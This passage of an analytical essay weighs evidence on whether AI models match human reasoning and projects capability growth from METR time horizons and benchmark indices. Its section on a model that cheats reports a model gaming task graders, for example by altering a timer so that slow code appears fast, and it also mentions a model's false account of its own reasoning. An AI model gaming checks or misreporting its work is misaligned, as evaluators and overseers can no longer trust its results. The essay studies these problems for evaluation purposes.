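Street and colleagues found no significant difference between GPT-4 and adults at the sixth order, although they report that GPT-4 exceeded adults there. Its 11-point lead amounts to 6 of 56 answers, because each order had only 14 statements, each asked under four conditions. The only significant difference between GPT-4 and adults was at the fifth order, where adults did better.

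The human column is also a harder standard than it looks. The human answer to each statement is the one that more than half of the participants gave. If each person has a 70% chance of being right about a statement, a majority of 50 people will almost always be right. GPT-4 therefore roughly equalled the majority vote of a group, and a typical individual would probably have scored lower.

Critics doubted that such scores would survive small changes to the stories. In an example by Tomer Ullman, a transparent bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn. Anyone looking at the bag can see the popcorn, but the model he tested answered that the character in the story would expect chocolate. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, found that models succeeded on some tests and failed on others, which suggested that their theory of mind wasn't robust.

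Later work partly explains these failures. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), models avoid many of the mistakes on Ullman's altered stories if the prompt states what the changes imply about the world, such as that people can see through a transparent bag. In those cases the models had misunderstood the physical situation, and could work out what the character believed once they understood it.

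*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) found that reasoning models coped consistently better with reworded prompts and altered stories. The researchers think these models have become more reliable at finding the right solution, rather than acquiring a new way of reasoning about minds. Greater reliability still strengthens the case that models can reason as well as people, since unreliability was the critics' main complaint.

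In the newest results, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 both scored 100% on Hi-ToM, a test of higher-order beliefs, with a method from *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026). To work out where Anna thinks Ben thinks the chocolate is, the method first constructs the story as Anna knows it, then uses that version to construct the story as Anna thinks Ben knows it. It then asks where the chocolate is in the final version. Each step is simple, but the researchers supplied the plan, so the score shows that the models can carry out nested reasoning, not that they would always organise it themselves.

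Some evidence also comes from inside models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The classifiers could separately identify what a character believed and what was true in the story. In Maxi's case, that would mean the model represents both the blue cupboard, where he believes the object is, and the green one, where it actually is.

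The same survey concludes that leading models match people on many of these tests but that their performance remains brittle. Still, they seem to have reached the level of an ordinary adult on written stories, since GPT-5's answers to the Strange Stories earned full marks more often than people's did. Models seem less able to use this ability in live interactions. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, written when GPT-5.4 was new, lists adversarial social situations, such as running a vending machine while a customer tries to scam them, among the things models do worse than almost anyone. Street and colleagues note that adults don't reliably use higher-order theory of mind in every social setting either.

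### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, whose story analogies came up earlier, also gave GPT-3 letter puzzles like this one: if a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? The answer is i j k m, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In their 2023 paper, GPT-3 matched or beat university students in most of the tests.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that GPT-3 was relying on the familiar order of the alphabet. In 2024 they gave people and GPT models the same kind of puzzle with a scrambled one. Suppose that e and m trade places, so that the alphabet begins

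a b c d m f g h i j k l e n

In the reordered alphabet, m follows d and e follows l, so a b c d changes to a b c m, and i j k l changes to i j k e. A solver who understands the relation only has to look up the new order, but one who relies on habit will answer i j k m. People still did well on these versions, while the GPT models did much worse.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that a model could solve the altered puzzles if it was allowed to write and run code. They took this as evidence that the model had understood the analogy and only had trouble finding positions in an unfamiliar list. Their explanation is plausible, because the model still has to decide what the code should count. But people did the task without a computer, so a difference in robustness remains.

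For newer models, the closest evidence comes from picture puzzles that require finding a rule. In October 2025, GPT-5 earned only half marks for this ability in a broad set of tests by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues. The best models have since solved most of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which a habit learned from the alphabet can't explain. They have probably caught up with ordinary adults on short, self-contained analogies. The puzzles test much less well whether a reasoner can decide which of many relations matter, as it must when comparing a war with a lawsuit or a cell with a factory.

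### Knowing when an answer is wrong

A good reasoner also has to know how much to trust each conclusion. Researchers test this by asking many questions, requesting a confidence level with each answer, and comparing the stated confidence with how often the answers are correct. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it claims 90% confidence.

Averages can hide a problem here. Suppose a model is 50% confident in half of its answers and gets 80% of those right, but is 90% confident in the other half and gets only 60% of those right. Its average confidence and its overall accuracy are both 70%, so it looks perfectly calibrated. A better measure compares confidence with accuracy separately in each group:

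calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |confidence − share correct|

Here that gives ½ × 30 + ½ × 30 = 30 percentage points. Relying on this model would be dangerous because it is most often wrong when it sounds most certain.

Todd considers models worse than almost all humans at judging how confident they should be, although he gives no measurements. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests a related failure, making up facts. One sample question asks for the key strategy in Napoleon's South African campaign, and the right response is that he never fought there. GPT-5 scored zero for avoiding such inventions. Because the scale is coarse, this means that GPT-5 made things up too often to earn any marks, not that it did so every time.

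Noticing that one's method has stopped working is a separate skill. Hendrycks and colleagues tested it with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player sorts cards that differ in colour, shape and number by an unstated rule, and hears only "right" or "wrong" after each card. Once the player has found the rule, it changes without warning. Someone who has been sorting by colour has to realise from a few wrong answers that the rule has changed, and then try another. GPT-5 scored zero on this as well.

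That result is probably out of date. The games in ARC-AGI-3 also require players to discover hidden rules from feedback, and GPT-6 Astra did well on them in September 2026. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a consultancy's blog post, Astra wrote its own software tools during a game. Doing well in a game is still easier than checking an argument, because players can see when a move has failed, while a person who writes a flawed proof has to find the flaw without any such signal. Claude's false account of how it did addition is a reason not to accept a model's report that it has checked its work.

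### Learning that outlasts the conversation

Hendrycks and colleagues test long-term memory storage with items such as "Please format the Balance Sheet to match the new standard discussed this week," a request that is easy for a colleague who attended the meeting. Other items ask what the two parties discussed yesterday, or how a novel draft from the day before ended. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on this test.

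Models can partly compensate by keeping a long record in their context or searching stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", because a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. They say long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and don't work for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. A harness that saves notes would let a model answer the question about yesterday's discussion, but it would be less help to someone who wanted the model to become a better bookkeeper after six months of corrections.

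A year later, this was still the clearest gap. Forrester says Astra learns during a single session but loses what it learned when the run ends.

### The case that human-level intelligence is here

In their *Nature* comment of February 2026, Chen and colleagues use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks a human can. Like Turing, they want to judge machines as we judge people, by what they say and which problems they solve, and to become more confident as evidence accumulates. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who rejects their conclusion, describes the argument as an inference to the best explanation, since general intelligence would explain success at conversation, mathematics, programming and writing more simply than a separate trick for each.

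Johnson describes a cascade of evidence with three tiers: Turing-test level, expert and superhuman. Chen and colleagues think the leading models have reached the first two. They don't think a machine needs to reach the third, since hardly any people do.

They have an answer to each of the usual objections, several of which Daily Nous quotes:

- Models make things up, but people also have false memories and often assert them confidently.
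- Models don't form their own goals, but neither would an oracle that answered every question correctly and spoke only when asked.
- Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.
- Models supposedly have no inner picture of the world, but having one requires only being able to say what would happen if things were different.
- Models need far more examples than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year.

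The answer about chess works only for abilities a model already has. If the task is to learn something new, such as a new game, the slow learner will do worse. The answer about the oracle has a similar limit. A system can reason about a question without choosing it, but the philosopher Will Conner replies that general intelligence may include forming new goals when circumstances change and pursuing them flexibly. A month-long project involves a good deal of that.

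### Does the argument beg the question?

The philosopher Edward Feser accuses Chen and colleagues of assuming what they set out to prove. The charge is fair if the step from behaviour to intelligence is a matter of definition. Searle and others deny that any amount of correct output is enough, and listing more of it can't refute them. The charge is weaker if the step is an inference to the best explanation, because behaviour is then evidence that other evidence could outweigh.

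Maudlin attacks the inference on those terms, arguing that it has to take account of everything we know, including how the system came about. Shoppers can recognise real fruit at a glance, but a glance would no longer be enough if they knew that many people had spent years making convincing imitations. Similarly, when a person without a phone gives an answer, we have good evidence that she worked it out, but we have no such assurance about a machine that engineers built to produce human-sounding text.

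Maudlin is right that the origin matters, but so does what researchers find when they look inside the models. The experiments in which "Texas" or "spider" served as a real intermediate step are the kind of evidence he asks for, though only for short inferences. He also says language models are proof that an unintelligent system can produce generally good output without being larger than the universe, but this begs the question too, because it assumes that the models are unintelligent.

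In Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), one contributor argued that models only interpolate, filling in between examples they have seen without ever going beyond them. Another replied that interpolation is hard even to define for a system trained on much of the internet, and that almost any new input counts as going beyond the examples when inputs can vary in so many ways. A third complained that the comparison is unfair because no human has a model's memory or computing power. He likened it to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we had achieved flight. This is a good objection to calling models efficient, but it doesn't show that their answers are worse.

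### General intelligence or AGI?

*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical blog post, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). General intelligence could mean the ability to do many different things reasonably well. AGI suggests the machines of science fiction, and many people use it interchangeably with superintelligence, though Chen and colleagues distinguish the two. A reader who accepts that a system can do many things reasonably well may therefore feel that she has also accepted that it is like the machines of science fiction.

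Daniel Story, another philosopher, finds a second shift. The comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but when critics mention tasks that involve moving a body, it dismisses those tasks as human-centred. A disembodied alien might well be intelligent, he says, but it wouldn't meet the comment's original definition. Limiting the definition to tasks that need no body would fix this, but it wouldn't help with the largest gap, remembering last week's work, because that needs no body.

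The same confusion returned with Astra. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given no evidence or definition. Forrester then declared that AGI was here by criteria it had published in 2025, but "barely competent". Todd's survey shows that definitions of AGI differ enough to allow such disagreement. Google DeepMind's compares a system with people skilled at each task, Geoffrey Hinton's requires it to equal humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and OpenAI's requires it to outperform them at most economically valuable work. Todd concluded that no model had yet met the most prominent definitions.

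### A profile with a zero in it

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they score models on ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by finding which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. The tests for models are descriptions of tasks with examples, and a person grades the model's performance.

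| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

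In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, planning and theory of mind, and lost marks only on finding rules and on the card-sorting test. In the planning example, the model must plan a 14-day trip to three cities with limited flights. In the theory-of-mind example, it must judge whether a shopper who picks up a closed can of crisps is likely to know that they are mouldy. Excluding vision, hearing and speed, which matter little in a typed conversation, GPT-5 has 44 points out of 70, or about 63%, and most of the missing points are for memory.

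The total depends heavily on how the scores are combined. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new should get credit towards general intelligence for being fast. One could instead multiply the ten scores, as fractions, and take the tenth root. GPT-5's total would then be zero, because it scores zero on memory storage. A single point there would raise the total to about 49%, which seems far too large a reward for so small an improvement. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a single total can mislead, and recommend reporting the full profile of scores.

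A score of 100% would describe someone who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a college degree guarantees. The paper gives no score for ordinary adults, so the 57% doesn't mean a little over half of an ordinary person's ability. The profile is also old, and in August 2026 the Hendrycks and colleagues website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory if it had a suitable harness, but doubted that it would reach 100% in every area.

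### Breadth, depth and strange mistakes

If "human level" means the breadth of an ordinary person, the best models are there or very close on written problems that one can finish in a sitting. They know more than most adults, write better and do far more mathematics. They fall short if "human level" also includes learning on the job, which every ordinary person does. Learning on the job requires lasting memory, which is part of nearly every task that takes more than a few days, so leaving it out removes most of what people do at work. That makes it too large an exception for Chen and colleagues to fit within "almost all" tasks.

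If the human level means an expert's depth, the results are more mixed. Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 difficult questions in more than 100 subjects. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that the top model score was 8.3% when the exam launched and 48.4% by February 2026, while human experts score around 90%. Nobody is an expert in 100 subjects, though, so a model that scores far below the specialists as a group can still score far above any one of them on the whole exam. Some expertise is also never written down. A contributor to Leiter Reports mentioned findings by law professors that models decide cases more like law students than like judges, and suggested that this is because judges leave some of their real reasons out of their written opinions.

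The standard could also be that models make no mistakes that a person would never make. According to the same discussion, the economist Gary Smith asked models to draw a possum and label five parts of its body. They drew the possum well but placed the labels more or less at random, with "ear" attached to a foot. Another contributor thought this was an engineering problem in how companies join image software to language models, and expected them to fix it within one to three years. Even so, a five-year-old wouldn't make this mistake. The objection is about the kind of error, not the number, so pointing out that people have false memories doesn't answer it.

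This last standard is the hardest to meet, and it is the one that matters most for being indistinguishable. If a model makes an inhuman mistake in 1% of its answers, a judge who asks four questions has about a 4% chance of seeing one. A judge who asks 100 questions has a chance of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

By then the model may have given better answers than most people would to the other 99.

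## How fast have capabilities grown, and what would five more years of the same give?

The best-known record of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. In 2023, GPT-4 had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person three and a half minutes. The best models of late 2026 reportedly manage tasks that take about a working week. Five more years of such growth would let models complete projects that take one person between three months and several centuries, depending on the assumed growth rate.

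METR wanted a scale that would stay useful as models improved. Models usually master a benchmark soon after it appears, and a harder one replaces it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that scores on the new benchmark aren't comparable with scores on the old one.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it works now. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a task that three people finish in 1, 2 and 4 hours counts as a two-hour task. The model attempts every task six times in a suitable harness, and a program scores the results.

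METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. One can write the curve as

P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, and h and β are the two numbers that best fit the model's results. When t equals h, P is ½, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.8, so the curve predicts that GPT-5 would complete an eight-hour task

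1 ÷ (1 + (480 ÷ 137)^0.8) ≈ 27%

of the time.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model works alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model can't get a long horizon by doing many short tasks in a row, since METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The steps in METR's long tasks are supposed to depend on one another, as when somebody debugs a complex system and each repair reveals a new fault.

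### From minutes to a working week

The table gives METR's estimates for some of the leading models. The first five come from METR (2026), which published a revised set of tasks in January. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
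| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

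In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The January values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are therefore somewhat too high. The correction matters little overall, because if horizons double every four months, a 20% cut equals less than six weeks of progress.

The width of the last two intervals is a bigger problem. To find the limit of a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and by early 2026 it had few left. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on 5 of those and estimated the rest. David Rein of METR warned that the result for Opus 4.6 was extremely noisy. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

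METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 20 November 2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. This figure is second-hand and comes from a different set of tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with those in the table.

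### How long a doubling takes

One can get a rough doubling time from any two models:

doubling time = months between them ÷ log₂(later horizon ÷ earlier horizon)

GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, and its horizon was about 61 times as long. That is 5.9 doublings, or one about every 4.9 months. METR instead fits a line through all the leading models, and the result depends on the starting year. In January 2026 it found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 (which METR describes as about seven months), 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Most later estimates are close to four months, including 4.2 months from the UK AI Security Institute, which used the 80% horizon. Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update.

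The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. METR found a doubling time of 109 days since 2024 with its older tasks and 89 days with its newer ones. Changing the tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so measured growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was faster even though the models hadn't changed.

Some doublings also seem to be easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with 26 models and dropped the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes were nearly as hard for models as 30-minute tasks, while above that range difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models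 went through the easy range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a trend that starts in 2023 includes some easy doublings that won't come again. These doublings can't explain the growth since early 2025.

The past year provides a small test of the competing doubling rates. A METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that Opus 4.5 could do tasks of about five hours, and that the older trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Astra came out a little over nine months after Opus 4.5. Starting from five hours, doubling every 196 days would have given Astra a horizon of about 14 hours, doubling every four months about 25 hours, and doubling every 89 days about 45 hours. If the working week reported for Astra means 40 hours, the faster rates were closer, although the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

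### Sixty more months

To extend the trend, one multiplies today's horizon by two for each doubling that fits into the period:

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(60 ÷ doubling time in months)

The table starts once from the 16 hours of Mythos Preview and once from a 40-hour week. A work-year is 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 60 months | Starting from 16 hours | Starting from 40 hours |
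|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 20.5 | 24 million hours (12,000 work-years) | 60 million hours (30,000 work-years) |
| 4 months | 15 | 524,000 hours (262 work-years) | 1.3 million hours (655 work-years) |
| 7 months | 8.6 | 6,100 hours (3 work-years) | 15,200 hours (7.6 work-years) |
| 12 months | 5 | 512 hours (13 working weeks) | 1,280 hours (32 working weeks) |

The projection depends much less on the starting point than on the doubling time. Moving from the bottom to the top of Mythos Preview's interval, from 8.5 to 55 hours, multiplies the result by 6.5, while shortening the doubling time from seven months to four multiplies it by 86. Even replacing the rounded seven months with METR's exact figure of 196 days raises the projection from 6,100 hours to about 10,200.

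The largest numbers in the table have no clear meaning, because METR defines a task's length by how long it takes a person, and a 40-year career contains only 80,000 working hours. At one doubling every four months, a model that starts at 16 hours passes that limit after about 49 months, and from then on there is no human time to compare it with. The faster rates imply that, before the end of 2031, a model would have an even chance of completing any software project that one person could finish in a career. At the slowest rate, it could do about three months of such work. We can't tell from the past record alone which rate will hold, because it doesn't show whether the causes of the growth will last.

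### Reliability shortens the horizon

A 50% horizon is a generous standard, since nobody would call an accountant reliable if half of her accounts were wrong. Toby Ord (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple way to work out the horizon at other success rates in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of a task. Its chance of success then halves with each additional stretch of length h, as a radioactive substance decays:

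P(t) = (½)^(t ÷ h)

Solving this for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = h × log₂(1 ÷ p)

The 80% horizon should therefore be 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be 0.0145 of it. For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, these are about 5.2 hours and 14 minutes. (The same assumption of a constant error rate explained much of the models' trouble with the Tower of Hanoi.)

Mythos Preview did worse than this. METR measured its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, which is 0.19 times its 50% horizon and close to GPT-5's ratio of 0.18 on the original tasks. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours, which would still be less than 5.2 hours.

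This is probably because tasks of the same length aren't equally hard. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures had come only from random slips, it would have succeeded about half the time on nearly every task. A model evidently fails at some short tasks because it can't do that kind of task at all, and these failures lower the 80% horizon much more than the 50% one.

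They should lower the 99% horizon even more. If METR's curve passes through 50% success at 16 hours and 80% at 3 hours 6 minutes, it reaches 99% at about 4 minutes. METR hasn't measured the 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

A model needs high reliability to pass as human under long questioning. If a 4-minute horizon at high reliability doubled as fast as the 50% horizon, it would reach an eight-hour working day in about 28 months at a four-month doubling time and about four years at a seven-month one. At a twelve-month doubling time it would take nearly seven years, which is too long for the claim about 2031. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend because its 50% and 80% horizons have done so on its own tasks.

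### What to do with a model that cheats

In June 2026 METR published three very different estimates of the 50% horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They differ because the model cheated in some attempts, getting a passing score by a route the task was not supposed to allow. The horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours under an intermediate treatment, and over 270 hours when METR counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

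The highest result is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. That is a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Sol had a shorter horizon than Mythos Preview by the strict count, but a far longer one than any earlier model by the lenient count.

This is a Clever Hans problem, because a passing score no longer shows that the model did the work. Suppose a task is to make a program faster, which would take an engineer 20 hours, and a model instead alters the timer so that the old version appears fast. The grader records a success on a 20-hour task for work that might take a person ten minutes. Finding the trick may require some reasoning, but the model hasn't done the reasoning that makes the task long.

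Pfungst had the same difficulty with the trials in which Hans might have peered around his small blinders, and he solved it by using larger ones. The equivalent for METR would be tasks on which cheating doesn't work. METR currently uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious attempts, which several people then check. This gets harder as models find tricks that the reviewers haven't thought of. Discarding the doubtful attempts could also bias the results, since a model may cheat mainly on the tasks it can't do without cheating.

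### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR chooses tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the resulting chart is therefore almost no help in predicting whether models will replace large numbers of workers. The tasks don't involve working with or competing against anyone else, and few punish a single mistake. Witkin also thinks the people METR timed were too few and too unrepresentative. METR acknowledges that its tasks are unrealistic. It has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when it is checked automatically.

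Most of the tasks also concern software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, but from very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a model might have a horizon of a week in one occupation and a few minutes in another.

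AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work. The first two rows of the table give estimates from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of how often coding agents complete research tasks without help. The last two rows come from fitting METR's type of curve to those estimates, so they are rough, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data.

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
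|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

These horizons are far shorter than METR's. Naam, who adjusts OpenAI's figures for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, also gets an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, and about 9 minutes for Google. He calculates that benchmark-based estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's. Part of the gap comes from whose time is measured. METR times somebody new to the project, and an expert who knows it well might finish up to ten times faster.

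Naam concludes that progress on real work is much slower than the benchmarks suggest. He is right about the 80% horizon, which hardly moved in the table. But the implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, or one doubling every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The two horizons can diverge like this if the agents got better at long tasks of the kinds they could already do and remained bad at others. OpenAI's breakdown fits this explanation, since agents succeed at 79% of the tasks that involve monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involve writing code to run finished models. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents.

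This makes high reliability very hard to extrapolate. If the 80% horizon on real work takes a year or more to double, the 99% horizon will probably not reach a working day by 2031, however fast the 50% horizon grows.

### A second series, from many benchmarks

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so doing well on a hard test raises a model's score more than doing well on an easy one. It can also compare models that took different tests, as long as enough tests overlap. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

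Epoch's estimates of the growth rate since 2024 are 14 and 15 points a year, nearly twice the earlier rate. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. METR found that Anthropic's version has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). That figure covers only Anthropic's models, and Naam attributes much of the increase in Anthropic's public results to catching up with the leaders.

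The two series agree fairly well. Naam notes that about five points on Epoch's index have gone with one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, that gives

12 × 5 ÷ 14 ≈ 4.3 months

per doubling. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because both measures favour work that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can use reinforcement learning most easily. It cautions that other abilities may not have sped up to the same degree.

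Five more years at 14 points a year would bring the best model to about 237. That is a gain of 70 points, compared with the 41 points between GPT-4 and Astra.

### Why neither scale has a human mark

Nobody can say whether 237 points would be enough for human-level reasoning, because the index compares models only with one another. Its units are arbitrary, set by Epoch when it gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. People could take the same tests, but a single score would describe them badly, because a typical adult does well on picture puzzles and badly on graduate physics, whereas a model may do the reverse.

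METR measures a task's difficulty by how many hours it takes people, counting only those who succeed. A model with an eight-hour horizon fails half of the eight-hour tasks, but the scale doesn't show how often skilled people fail them. To locate the human level, METR would have to record how often skilled people fail at each task length and find the length at which the model does equally well. Even then, the result would apply only to tasks like these. Second Thoughts was therefore right to reject the popular reading of METR's 2025 study as a sign that AGI would arrive within five years.

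Direct comparisons on tasks that require judgement are more informative about reasoning. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests from METR's November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, although the same generation of models could do a week of programming. Weighing an argument may take a person only a few minutes, but it is much closer to higher-order reasoning than repairing a program is.

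## What could slow, stop or speed up progress?

Capabilities will keep growing at the recent rate only if the causes of that growth last. Some researchers think the present design lacks something that scaling can't supply, and others expect data, chips or money to run short. Progress could also speed up, because AI systems now do part of the research that improves them. Companies can also choose to slow down, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they suspended some of their training in 2026.

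### Can a model learn about the world from text?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is the best-known critic of scaling large language models (LLMs). Before leaving Meta in 2025, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he called them a dead end in July 2026. In a Paris lecture that September, he described them as very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by October he was calling Dario Amodei "deluded". The two disagree about capability as well as risk, since LeCun doubts that this technology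 could become capable enough to endanger humanity.

He argues that a model can learn from text how people describe the world without learning how the world works. Kiến Thức's *Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* gives his comparison between a typical model's training text and what a child sees in its first four years:

20 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 60 terabytes

16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

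The article rounds the child's total to nearly 100. The child can also experiment, for example by pushing a cup off a table to see what happens. A report by AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI researchers, adds that writers leave much common sense out of text because they assume readers already have it.

LeCun's alternative is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which builds an internal representation of its surroundings and predicts how that representation will change. Given video of a ball rolling behind a sofa, such a system should predict that the ball will come out the other side, without predicting every detail of the picture.

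If LeCun is right, language models should keep failing when they have to work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves. That prediction has held up poorly in simple environments such as the ARC-AGI-3 games, which GPT-6 Astra handled well, but better in messier ones. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* notes that models have improved much more slowly at using ordinary websites and programs than at coding, and one likely reason is that their training includes far less high-quality visual data.

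The best reply to LeCun is that bytes are a poor measure of what a learner can use. Most of what a child sees each second is the same as what they saw the second before. People born blind receive almost none of those 115 terabytes, yet they reason as well as anyone else. They can still touch and move things, so LeCun may be right that interaction matters. But developers can let a language model interact with games and simulations without giving up its design.

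### Do models fail outside familiar cases?

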